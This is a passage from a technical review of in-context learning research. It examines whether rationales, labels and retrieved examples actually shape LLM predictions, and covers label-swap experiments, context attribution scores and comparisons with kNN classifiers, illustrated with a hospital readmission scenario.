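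The gap on SNARKS may be smaller than it looks. Dhaini and colleagues took their six examples from questions the tested model had failed, then left those questions out of the scoring. They may still have scored the prompts without examples on all 181 SNARKS questions. If so, removing the six failures would raise the plain prompt's score from 56.6% to 58.5%, and the examples without rationales, at 58.7%, would have added almost nothing. The step-by-step score could rise to as much as 77.8%, which would leave the best rationales less than 4 points ahead.

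GPT-4o-mini was both a tested model and a source of rationales. On SNARKS, it scored 51.2% with rationales from the "model's own" condition and 80.5% with those from the "GPT-4o-mini" condition, although it wrote both sets. The conditions differed in the style of the rationales and in the instructions for the new question. The instructions were to answer first and then explain in the "model's own" condition, but to explain first in the conditions with outside rationales, including "GPT-4o-mini".

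So the comparison between sources is also a comparison between layouts. The models' own rationales may look weak partly because the prompt discouraged reasoning before the answer. Their strong result on Boolean expressions fits this explanation if the models ignored the instruction to answer first on that task. Llama-8B did so in a prompt that Dhaini and colleagues reproduce, where it followed the layout of the examples and worked through the expression before answering. In a similar prompt for ECQA, Llama-70B gave its answer first, as instructed.

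A fair test would keep the instruction the same and vary only the rationales. Reasoning models such as o1-preview, which don't need such an instruction, would probably gain less from rationales than these four models did.

### Rationales from the wrong example

If a rationale helps because of its content, it should stop helping when it is attached to a different example. Dhaini and colleagues tested this by swapping rationales between examples from the same benchmark while keeping the examples and their answers fixed. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the models' own rationales, 5.2 with human ones, 10.2 with GPT-4o-mini's and 6.4 with o3-mini's. It fell by 7.5 points when the rationales came from a different benchmark.

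They measured these losses against prompts with matching rationales, using examples selected by a faithfulness score. A prompt with swapped rationales can therefore show a loss and still score at least as well as one without rationales. Their appendix gives scores for the same examples without rationales, so swapped rationales can be compared with none. Each swapped score below is the score with matching rationales minus the reported loss.

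| Benchmark | No rationales | GPT-4o-mini, matching | GPT-4o-mini, swapped | o3-mini, matching | o3-mini, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4% | 77.0% | 64.6% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| e-SNLI | 73.7% | 74.3% | 58.1% | 72.1% | 59.3% |
| SNARKS | 61.4% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 75.5% |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2% | 92.6% | 74.5% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Causal judgment | 62.6% | 62.6% | 54.0% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
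| GSM8K | 76.5% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 70.6% | 65.8% |

On SNARKS, swapped rationales still beat no rationales by 14 points. They scored 75.9% and 75.5%, almost the same as the 75.2% that the models reached by reasoning step by step without examples. So most of the SNARKS gain did not require the right rationale, or perhaps any rationale.

In the cross-benchmark test on Boolean expressions, Dhaini and colleagues attached explanations of sarcasm to logic problems, so that "False and not (True) or True" came with a note about someone who calls a person "my bestie" after years without speaking. Accuracy was about 82%, which is 9 points below the score with matching explanations but well above the 73.2% for the same examples without explanations, even though a note about sarcasm can't teach a model to evaluate logical expressions. In one of these prompts, Llama-8B ignored the sarcasm, worked through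 the expression correctly and gave the right answer.

The content of the rationales did matter on the four other benchmarks, where the models were less accurate with swapped rationales than with none. For example, one ECQA prompt with explanations from e-SNLI asked about sanctions against a school. Llama-70B wrote that a woman checking her baggage was probably on her way to an airport, then chose the wrong answer. It had imitated the subject matter of the rationales as well as their layout.

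The difference in accuracy between matching and swapped rationales overstates the benefit of a correct rationale, because it also includes the harm of a wrong one. On ECQA, even matching rationales lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points compared with the same examples without rationales, no matter who wrote the rationales.

### Selecting rationales by their measured faithfulness

Dhaini and colleagues also asked whether a model's own rationales help more when they are faithful. They scored each rationale with two automated measures. The first averages three scores: whether questions generated from the rationale can be answered from it, whether the model changes its answer when the rationale is rewritten to support another option, and whether the model detects missing information when the keywords it chose are removed. The second makes the smallest edit that would support a different answer and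 counts the rationale as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

Both measures are closer to tests of whether the model follows a text in its prompt, and neither fits the first section's definition of a faithful explanation. Every example was a question that the model had got wrong, and the rationale in the prompt supported the right answer. The rationale can't describe what determined the model's original prediction, because that prediction was a different answer.

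The two measures gave conflicting results for about half the rationales, which is as often as would be expected by chance if each label were a coin toss. Some of this disagreement may come from the cut-off for the first measure, which gives a continuous score. Dhaini and colleagues set the cut-off to label the top quarter of rationales as faithful, but for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, at least 158 of 250 received that label, presumably because many were tied at the cut-off.

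Selecting the highest-scoring rationales raised average accuracy by 1.0 point on the first measure and 0.9 on the second. The 1.0-point gain is due to a single result, Llama-70B's 35-point improvement on GSM8K. Without it, the average change over the other 23 combinations of model and benchmark would be slightly negative.

Selecting the rationales with the lowest faithfulness scores lowered average accuracy by 3.5 and 4.1 points on the two measures, but GSM8K again skews the averages. On the second measure, GSM8K accuracy fell from 69.0% to 30.7%. On the other five benchmarks together, accuracy was higher with the least faithful rationales (73.7%) than with the most faithful (72.0%) or a random selection (70.9%).

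Selecting different rationales also meant selecting different examples. When Dhaini and colleagues removed the rationales from the high-scoring prompts, the examples alone still beat random examples by 2.7 and 2.5 points, more than twice the gain from selecting faithful rationales. The small gains are therefore not evidence that faithfulness made the rationales useful. Similarly, in earlier work by Krishna and colleagues that used keywords as explanations, GPT-3 scored 64.3% when examples were chosen for the faithfulness of their explanations and 67.2% when they were chosen by confident mistakes.

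### A trial that separates similarity from rationales

Dhaini and colleagues did not retrieve examples to suit each question, so their results can't show how much a rationale adds when the example is similar to the question. Patient C's rationale, about kidney disease, is useful for another patient with the disease but not for one with a broken wrist, which suggests that rationales should help more when the examples are similar. But a similar example may already give the model enough information to answer, in which case the rationale would add little.

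A two-by-two trial could settle this. The hospital would run every patient through four prompts: random examples without rationales, random examples with them, retrieved examples without them, and retrieved examples with them. The gain from rationales can then be calculated separately for random and for retrieved examples. The difference between those gains, called the interaction, shows whether similarity makes rationales more useful:

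$$\text{interaction} = (A_{\text{retrieved, with}} - A_{\text{retrieved, without}}) - (A_{\text{random, with}} - A_{\text{random, without}})$$

Here *A* is the accuracy in each arm. A positive interaction means that rationales add more to retrieved examples than to random ones.

Shi, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing LLMs Explanations to Boost Surrogate Models in Tabular Data Classification*, ran a trial with all four arms. They used Llama2-7B, an old and small model, to make yes-or-no predictions from table rows about bank customers, credit applicants, heart patients and incomes. Each prompt had four examples from a pool of 100. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, which simply named the five features of each row that mattered most for its answer. These are the average accuracies:

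| Examples | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.94% | 56.93% |
| Selected by similarity | 57.14% | 65.06% |

Rationales raised accuracy by 3.0 points with random examples and by 7.9 points with selected ones, an interaction of 4.9 points. This supports the idea that a rationale is more useful when it comes from a similar case. The interaction was positive on three of the four datasets and negative on the incomes dataset. On the heart data, the closest to the hospital's problem, rationales lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 56.6% with random examples and raised it from 67.8% to 73.1% with selected ones.

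Shi and colleagues' trial doesn't fully separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of selecting examples. They used the rationales to decide which features to keep in the text before measuring similarity, so the arm with selected examples and no rationales still benefited from the rationales. The prompts with rationales also led the model to name important features before its answer. The effect of reading rationales is therefore still mixed with the effect of writing them, as in Dhaini and colleagues' results.

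The predictions were also poor. Without selection or rationales, the model was right about only 35.2% of the bank customers, and the full method raised this to 55.3%. Because the question was yes-or-no, reversing every one of the original predictions would have given 64.8%, more than the full method achieved. With such a low starting point, the gain may have come from correcting a bias towards one answer.

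Like the Medprompt trial, other studies cover only part of the design. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) compared random examples with retrieved ones, both with machine-written reasoning. The two kinds of examples gave the same accuracy on each of three sets of mathematics problems (84% on AQuA, 92% on SVAMP and 90% on GSM8K). But each set had only 50 or 100 questions, and the search matched words, which may be a poor guide to the method a problem requires, since two problems about trains can need different calculations.

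*Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a benefit from retrieval. Choosing rationales at random lowered F1 scores by 12.68% and 8% on two datasets, although the paper ambiguously describes this condition as a random selection of the "most similar" rationales. Adding the correct label to the rationale did not improve performance, perhaps because the model copied the label instead of reasoning about the new case. For some tasks, the label may therefore be less useful than the rationale.

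A hospital that ran the two-by-two trial would need to instruct the model in all four arms to write its reasons before its prediction. Otherwise, only the arms with rationales would benefit from writing reasons first. The trial would also need many patients, because an interaction combines the random error of four scores. With accuracy near 75% and 1,000 separate patients in each arm, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, so an interaction of 5 points would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Giving all four prompts to the same patients would reduce the error. Shi and colleagues used the same test patients throughout, but their heart data had only 92.

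## Experiments that change or remove retrieved examples

Examples can raise accuracy through their layout or by prompting the model to write reasons, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the model used their content. A more direct test changes only one thing in the prompt. Suppose a model gives a man with heart failure an 80% probability of readmission. A researcher then changes the outcome of Patient B, one of the retrieved examples, to "not readmitted" and runs the prompt again. If the probability falls to 55%, Patient B's outcome affected the prediction. The model still predicts readmission, so a test that recorded only the predicted label would miss this effect.

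A model's output is often partly random, so researchers running this test should compare probabilities or average many runs. Almost any edit can also shift a prediction slightly, so they should make a trivial edit as well, such as changing Patient B's age from 68 to 69, to see how large a shift to disregard.

### Random labels and wrong labels

The best-known experiment of this kind suggested that the examples' labels hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 randomly chosen examples, first with correct labels and then with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 datasets. They ran each model with two scoring methods and counted each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification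 and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

A random label is often correct, however. With two possible labels, about eight of the 16 examples keep the correct label. Min and colleagues therefore also tried examples with only wrong labels. In three of the four combinations of model and task they report, the examples kept 92% to 100% of their benefit over a prompt without examples. In the fourth, the model GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

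Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered it by between 3 and 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by between 5 and 16 points under the ordinary scoring method, which uses the probability of each label given the text. So the models did use the examples, mainly to learn what the texts and the possible answers look like.

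Many predictions can also change even when the score changes little. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested random examples on nine classification datasets with Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation. In all nine datasets, the examples turned many wrong answers right and a comparable number of right answers wrong.

Long and colleagues divided the benefit of examples into three parts. Examples can stop the model from giving an answer outside the allowed labels, such as "neutral" when the only options are positive and negative. They can also stop it from wording a valid answer in a way that the scoring program doesn't recognize. The third part, called discrimination, is the net number of valid answers that change from wrong to right, divided by the number of queries. With random examples, most of the benefit came from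 the first two parts. An instruction that listed the allowed labels did about as well as the examples for three of the four models.

Wrong labels sharply reduced discrimination but left the other two parts almost unchanged. Long and colleagues suggest that this is why wrong labels had so little effect in earlier work. This explanation fits their own chat models, but it can't fully account for the earlier result. Min and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so the models in that experiment could not answer outside the list, with or without examples.

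### Labels matter more on similar examples

Min and colleagues chose their examples at random. A random example has little bearing on the query, so changing its label should matter less than changing the label of a similar example. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Z-ICL*, using GPT-J on three sets of customer reviews. Random labels did little harm to accuracy when the examples were random, but significantly lowered it when the examples were the query's nearest neighbours.

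In one case, the query was "This may be a really cool player, but it's not worth the price." One of the three examples said that a player was not worth any price. The model predicted "great" when that example had the label "great", and "terrible" when the researchers changed only that label to "terrible".

Lyu and colleagues named this tendency the copying effect. To measure it, they put an exact copy of the query among the examples, with either the correct label or the wrong one. The table shows how often the prediction matched the label on the copy.

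| Label on the copy | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The second row is better evidence of copying, because a model unaffected by the copy would still match a correct label whenever it classified the review correctly. GPT-J scored 84.4% on these reviews with ordinary random examples, so without a copy it would give the wrong label about 16% of the time. A copy with the wrong label raised that rate to 74%. GPT-NeoX, the larger of the two models, copied more often.

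When labels are unreliable, similar examples can be worse than random ones because the model copies their labels. Lyu and colleagues gave random labels to sentences from a general collection of texts and used them as examples. On one set of reviews, GPT-J scored 77.8% with random sentences, 73.2% with no examples and 62.1% with the sentences most similar to the query. The score rose to 80.1% when they replaced each closest match with the sentence next to it in the source text, and replaced the label words with synonyms so that the model had no exact label to copy. A hospital with errors in its recorded outcomes faces the same risk, which would increase if its search found more similar cases.

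Long and colleagues changed which cases the model saw and kept every label correct. They looked up the query's true class and then retrieved the five most similar examples either from that class only or from the other classes only. For the man with heart failure, who did return, this would mean showing him with his nearest neighbours among readmitted patients, or with his nearest neighbours among those who stayed well. (No hospital could do this in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.)

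Similar examples from the other classes lowered accuracy on all four models. This could be because the prompt never showed the correct label, so the model may not have treated it as an option. But similar examples lowered accuracy more than randomly chosen examples from the other classes, which also lack the correct label. The models were therefore following the labels of cases that resembled the query. Every example was genuine and correctly labelled, yet following them faithfully led the models to wrong answers.

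Retrieving examples only from the query's true class gave Llama2 and Mistral much better discrimination than ordinary retrieval. But with only one label in the prompt, all the models gave more answers that were not on the list of options or were in the wrong format. The examples need to be similar to the query and show more than one answer.

The results of these experiments are consistent once we account for how similar the examples are to the query. When the examples are dissimilar, their labels mostly show the model which answers are possible, and random labels do that nearly as well as correct ones. The model treats labels on similar examples as evidence about the query. Retrieval selects similar examples, so the finding that labels barely matter doesn't apply to it.

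### Tests on newer models

If reversing the examples' labels lowers a model's accuracy against the true labels, the examples influenced the model. If the model also starts giving the reversed labels consistently, it has adopted the new rule. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy over eight classification tasks with eight correctly labelled examples, compared with 69.5% without examples. Reversed labels lowered its accuracy, but it never adopted the new rule in place of the ordinary meaning of the label words.

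In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), researchers swapped labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" in tasks where the model has to interpret a supplied text, then scored the model against the swapped labels. All the models learned the swap to some degree, including those that don't use the transformer design behind most language models. The two studies used different tasks and models, so it is unclear which difference explains their different results. Either result shows that the models used the labels.

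The effect of reversing labels also depends on the task. In *Learn to Select* (2025), which chose examples for each query, reversed labels substantially lowered accuracy on two sets of reviews but had less effect on separating opinions from factual statements. The researchers suggest that this is because reversing "positive" and "negative" contradicts the text more directly than reversing the labels in the other task.

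*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that giving every example in a prompt the same label can reduce accuracy far more than giving the examples random labels. Six small models had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fitted a cat or a dog. When all eight examples were labeled "cat", five of the models recognized 0% or 1% of the dogs, and the sixth recognized 12%. With balanced labels, the models recognized between 51% and 86%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels.

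These figures cover only the dogs. A model that always answered "cat" would score 0% here but 50% on an equal mix of cats and dogs. As Liu acknowledges, always answering "cat" is also a reasonable inference from eight examples all labelled "cat". But when the examples had varied, meaningless labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", the models still gave "dog" less than 0.2% of the probability, and gave these words between 42% and 67%. They seem to have treated the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers.

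Prompts whose examples all have the same label would be common at the hospital. If 15% of patients return within 30 days, none of three random patients will have returned 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and the figure is probably higher for three similar patients. The model might then overlook readmission, which the ward wants to catch. Liu's main tests used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. In one instruction-trained model, using the chat format it was trained on reduced the gap between balanced and single-label prompts to 18 points, but the effect of this remedy varied across model families.

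Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B. The prompt paired descriptions with words, and the model had to name a new object from its description, such as the moon from "Earth's natural satellite". The researchers corrupted the examples, then replaced part of the model's internal state with the same part from a run with intact examples. This recovered up to 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct answer when they had corrupted the descriptions, and 88% when they had corrupted the words. The content of the examples therefore affects the computation that produces the answer. But the examples were random, and a description of another object doesn't indicate that the answer is "moon". The model was probably using the examples to work out the task, not as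 evidence from similar cases.

None of these experiments used the large commercial models of 2026. A stronger model might rely less on a mislabelled retrieved example because it has more knowledge from training, or follow the wrong label more closely because it is better at using its prompt.

### Scoring an example by removing it

Changing labels shows whether recorded outcomes matter. To find out how much each example contributed to a prediction, researchers remove the examples one at a time. The attribution score of example *i* for a prediction *y* is

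$$s_i = \log p(y \mid \text{all examples, query}) - \log p(y \mid \text{all examples except } i, \text{query})$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means removing the example halved the probability of the prediction. A score of zero means removal did not change the probability, and a negative score means the example had made the prediction less likely.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the general task of scoring parts of a prompt this way "context attribution". They distinguish parts that cause the model to make a statement, which the score above measures, from parts that merely support the statement.

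The method can fail badly when two examples are alike. Patient B had several stays, so the archive may hold two nearly identical records for her, B1 and B2. Similarity search gives duplicates the same score, as *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) points out, so it would tend to retrieve both. Suppose that the prompt contains A, B1 and B2, and that the model gives these invented probabilities:

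| Examples in the prompt | Probability of "readmitted" |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A | 40% |
| B1 or B2 | 86% |
| A with B1 or B2 | 78% |
| B1 and B2 | 88% |
| A, B1 and B2 | 80% |

Removing B1 from the full prompt lowers the probability from 80% to 78%, because B2 still supplies the same information. B1's score is log(0.80/0.78) = 0.03, and B2's is the same. Removing A raises the probability to 88%, so A scores log(0.80/0.88) = −0.10. By these scores, Patient A had nearly four times as much influence as either record of Patient B. But removing B1 and B2 together halves the probability to 40%, a score of 0.69, so the individual scores understate the influence of Patient B's records.

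Testing each example alone has the opposite problem: it can overstate the combined effect of similar examples. Adding B1 to an empty prompt raises the log-probability by log(0.86/0.45) = 0.65, and so does adding B2. These effects sum to 1.30, but adding both examples raises the log-probability by only 0.67. *TraceICL* (2026), a system for choosing examples that combine images and text, defines influence by removal but estimates it by testing each candidate alone, which takes less computation. It then subtracts a penalty for similarity to examples already chosen, because near-duplicates add little after the first.

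A better score averages an example's effect over combinations of the other examples. Adding B1 raises the log-probability by 0.65 when the prompt has no other examples, 0.67 when it has A, 0.02 when it has B2, and 0.03 when it has both. The average is 0.34. B2 also gets 0.34 and A stays at −0.10, so Patient B's records now score higher than Patient A's.

Twenty examples can be kept or removed in more than a million combinations, so ContextCite runs the model on only a random sample of them, in which each part of the prompt is equally likely to be present or absent. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the original response from which parts are present, and uses each part's fitted weight as its score. In one case, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. So few runs can be enough because usually only a few sentences affect a given statement in the response, and the fitting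 procedure sets most of the other weights to zero.

### Checking attribution scores

Attribution scores are useful if they predict what happens when someone removes several examples at once. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests this. The researcher draws random combinations of examples and records the actual probability of the original response with each, *f*(*v*). The predicted value for a combination is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it:

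$$\hat f(v) = \sum_{i \in v} s_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \ldots, f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1), \ldots, \hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

Here *ρ* is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual values rank the combinations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Over the eight combinations of A, B1 and B2, the LDS is 0.93 for the averaged scores and 0.85 for the simple removal scores. The second figure is surprisingly high, since the simple removal scores miss most of Patient B's influence. They predict that deleting both of her records will lower the log-probability by 0.05, when the true drop is 0.69. LDS doesn't penalize this error because it compares only how the predicted and true values rank the combinations. The averaged scores' LDS is still below 1 because adding up fixed scores can't capture that B2 matters only when B1 is absent.

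*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares several methods on question answering and news summaries. With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite had an LDS between 0.87 and 0.97 on three datasets, and a fast approximation of removing one part at a time had an LDS between 0.76 and 0.88. These prompts contained articles rather than labelled examples, whose effects may combine less regularly. In Liu's experiment, changing the eighth label to "cat" took Qwen3-8B from 42% to 0%. Adding up separate contributions would not predict this drop from the effects of the earlier labels.

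Another check tests separately whether a part of the prompt is sufficient and whether it is necessary. Trinh and colleagues first measured how much the full context raised accuracy on cybersecurity questions. They then measured how much of that gain remained when they kept only the highest-scoring passage, and how much disappeared when they deleted only that passage. With Qwen3-32B and ContextCite's scores, the top passage alone produced 57% of the gain, but deleting it removed only 7%. The other passages evidently repeated much of its information, as B2 repeats much of B1's, so a hospital that ran only the deletion test would wrongly conclude that the passage was nearly useless.

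### When the model already knew the answer

A model's training can supply much the same information as a retrieved example, and experimenters can't remove that information by editing the prompt. Removing all three patients may therefore change the prediction little even if the model used them, and a prediction that agrees with Patient B's outcome may still have come from the model's training.

Trinh and colleagues studied this by controlling what the models had learned. They further trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context from three passages based on those documents and three based on documents left out of the training. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, before and after the training.

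Three of the four methods gave lower scores after the training, although the passages had not changed. Agreement between the rankings from the two versions of a model was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. In one illustration, a passage correctly describes a command in a programming library but scores low because the model has already learned the command. Someone who took the score as a measure of relevance would discard this passage even though it supports the answer.

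They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the attribution scores are unfaithful, which seems too strong for scores based on removal. If the model gives the same answer without a passage, a score near zero is accurate because the answer didn't depend on having that passage in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the passage was irrelevant. The failure to separate the two sources is also weaker evidence than it appears, because none of the four methods was designed to separate them. Trinh and colleagues had to add rules that turned the scores into guesses about the source, and better rules might do better. They also used a short training run as a substitute for the original training data, which the models' developers have not made public.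 Their practical warning still holds, because a low score can mean that the model ignored an example, that another example repeated it, or that the model could already answer without it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for evidence in the model's internal states instead. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, is named after psychologists' work on how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined. It runs the model with and without a retrieved passage and compares the states at the last position in the prompt. At each selected layer, it measures how far the passage moved the state along one chosen direction. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

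The main test used 250 passages from Wikipedia. Half came from before March 2017, which the models had probably seen in training, and half from after February 2018, which Yu and colleagues treated as unseen. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random seen passage than to a random unseen one, where chance is 0.5. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

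The method detects whether a model has seen a passage before. Yu and colleagues state that it cannot certify whether any individual answer came from the passage or from memory. A model may have seen a passage in training and still read the answer from the prompt. It may also answer from memory when the passage is new, because other training texts contained the same fact. The absence of a signal does not rule out the use of memory, which could leave no detectable trace.

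Even the detection of exposure is open to doubt. The seen and unseen passages come from different years, so the detector may partly be recognizing the age of the text. Yu and colleagues matched passages on similarity to control for topic, but that doesn't remove the difference in dates. On another set of Wikipedia passages, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to a mismatch between the sources of the seen and unseen texts, but this explanation is not convincing, because such a mismatch would normally make the texts easier to tell apart.

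The method would not help the hospital much in any case. The hospital's patient records are private, so they were presumably not in the model's training data, and the method would only confirm that. The model may answer from general medical knowledge instead of Patient B's record, and no test of a single document can detect that knowledge.

Yu and colleagues say that real source attribution will need experiments designed to force the model to use a known source. The hospital could try this by giving the past patients invented outcomes that follow an arbitrary rule, such as readmission for everyone admitted on a Tuesday. Medical knowledge can't supply that rule, so predictions that followed it for new patients would have to come from the examples. This would show that the model can learn from past cases when its medical knowledge doesn't help. With the real outcomes restored, that knowledge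 would be useful again, and the model might go back to relying on it.

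## Comparisons with simple classifiers given the same examples

A model whose prediction depends on the retrieved examples might, for example, count their outcomes, give most weight to the closest patient, or use them as cues to what matters in heart failure. To narrow this down, researchers give the same examples to a simple, transparent classifier, usually kNN, and compare its predictions with the model's one by one. For the man with heart failure, patients A, B and C go into the prompt and also into kNN, which predicts readmission by a vote of two to one. If the model matches the vote for patient after patient, even when the vote is wrong, then the vote is at least a good description of how the model behaves.

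A language model and a simple classifier can be equally accurate without making the same predictions. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested kNN and Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, on a set of credit records. Both were right 73.6% of the time, but they disagreed on 9.6% of the records, and each was right on about half of those.

### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two classifiers agree can also mislead, because they will often agree by chance if one outcome is much commoner than the other. Suppose the hospital compares the model with kNN on 100 patients and gets these invented results:

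| | kNN: readmitted | kNN: not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: readmitted | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Model: not readmitted | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 patients. But two classifiers that each picked 20 patients at random would both pick the same patient 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both pass over the same patient 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p<sub>o</sub>* for the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* for the agreement expected by chance,

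$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The model and kNN in this example agree on 80% of patients, but that is only about three eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.38.

### Six text datasets

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared kNN with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, which were all small and already old by 2026. They retrieved between 1 and 30 similar examples for each text and gave every classifier the same ones. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results with ten examples. The "same label" column combines two rates they report, one for texts whose ten examples all had one label and one for the remaining texts. Relevance is the share of examples that GPT-4o-mini itself rated as relevant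 to the text.

| Dataset | kNN accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Same label | Kappa | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 88% | 89% | 91% | 0.87 | 93% |
| News Category (ten news topics) | 82% | 87% | 84% | 0.67 | 84% |
| SST-2 (favourable or unfavourable reviews) | 72% | 92% | 72% | 0.44 | 93% |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 78% | 78% | 93% | 0.33 | 87% |
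| SemEval-2019 (attitude of online posts) | 46% | 70% | 49% | 0.30 | 87% |
| AuTexTification (human or machine author) | 59% | 58% | 56% | 0.09 | 51% |

On AG News, GPT-4o-mini and kNN were about equally accurate and gave mostly the same labels. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini was far more accurate than kNN, so it can't have been simply counting labels. Even when all ten neighbours had the same label, it chose the other label for about 13% of reviews.

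The last row shows why kappa is useful. On AuTexTification the two accuracies are almost equal, but the predictions agree on only 56% of texts, which is barely better than chance with two labels. On Implicit Prompts the two agreed on 93% of texts, but mostly because both called nearly everything offensive, and kappa is only 0.33. Predictions for a hospital where 85% of patients stay well could easily show similarly high agreement with a low kappa.

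Narnoli and Surdeanu explain the differences by arguing that language models behave much like kNN when the examples are relevant and rely on parametric knowledge when they are not. As evidence, they report a correlation between relevance and kappa across the six datasets. When a person rated relevance, the correlation rose from 0.56 with one example to 0.73 with ten and 0.80 with twenty. When GPT-4o-mini rated all the texts, it was between 0.67 and 0.69.

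Six datasets are too few to support a strong conclusion. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and none of these does. The correlation in the table's figures is 0.68, and it drops to 0.34 without AuTexTification. The relevance ratings are also unreliable. On a sample of 50 SemEval texts, the human rater judged 21% of the examples relevant and GPT-4o-mini judged 57% relevant, but GPT-4o-mini's figure for the whole dataset was 87%.

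Even a solid correlation would not establish the cause, as Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge. On news topics, two quite different methods will usually agree because both are usually right. An article about airlines has neighbours about airlines, which usually have the same label, but a language model can also recognize a business story without seeing any examples. Accuracy alone doesn't explain all the agreement on AG News, though. The two classifiers agreed on 91% of articles, but would have agreed on only about 79% if their errors were unrelated, so they made many of the same mistakes. The model may have copied misleading neighbours, or some articles may have debatable labels that any sensible classifier would get wrong.

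To test whether models fall back on what they already know, the paper also compares each model's answers with ten poor examples to its answers with none, on 50 texts per dataset. Only 7 of the 18 kappas exceed 0.60, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement, and four of those are GPT-4o-mini's. The paper nevertheless describes the "vast majority" as showing substantial to near-perfect agreement. On AuTexTification, Llama and Qwen had kappas of 0.09 and 0.05, so the poor examples changed many of their answers.

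The results on SemEval suggest a third possibility besides voting and memory, that the model learns something from the examples that a vote among them doesn't capture, perhaps how the annotators distinguished "neutral" from "irrelevant". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 58% with one example to 74% with 30, while kNN never got above 48%.

Narnoli and Surdeanu also found that the models' predictions were slightly closer to kNN's than to those of logistic regression, which learns a weight for each word. The difference varies by dataset, and the two classifiers used different representations of the text. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) provides some more direct evidence that language models can perform a nearest-neighbour search. It tested GPT-2, an early and small model, on simple logical functions. Some of the model's attention heads, components that draw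 information from earlier parts of the prompt, picked out the label of the example most similar to the query. This shows that the mechanism can exist in a model, but not that it produces a given prediction.

### Tables of numbers without names

A text classifier can use its knowledge of language as well as the examples. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) removed most of that help by giving Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models available, tables of numbers with columns identified only by index. The prompt contained the whole training set, 80% of the rows, and the model had to label all the remaining rows in one response, without tools or code. No retrieval step selected similar rows, so the model had to find any useful neighbours itself.

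Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 small datasets and first checked whether Claude had memorised them. They removed every row of one class from the training data and asked Claude to label the removed rows. A classifier like kNN scores zero on this test because it can only repeat labels it has seen. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for iris flowers and breast cancer, and to a large extent for banknotes and wines. Garnelo and Czarnecki took this as direct evidence of memorisation and excluded these four datasets, along with four others on which no method beat guessing.

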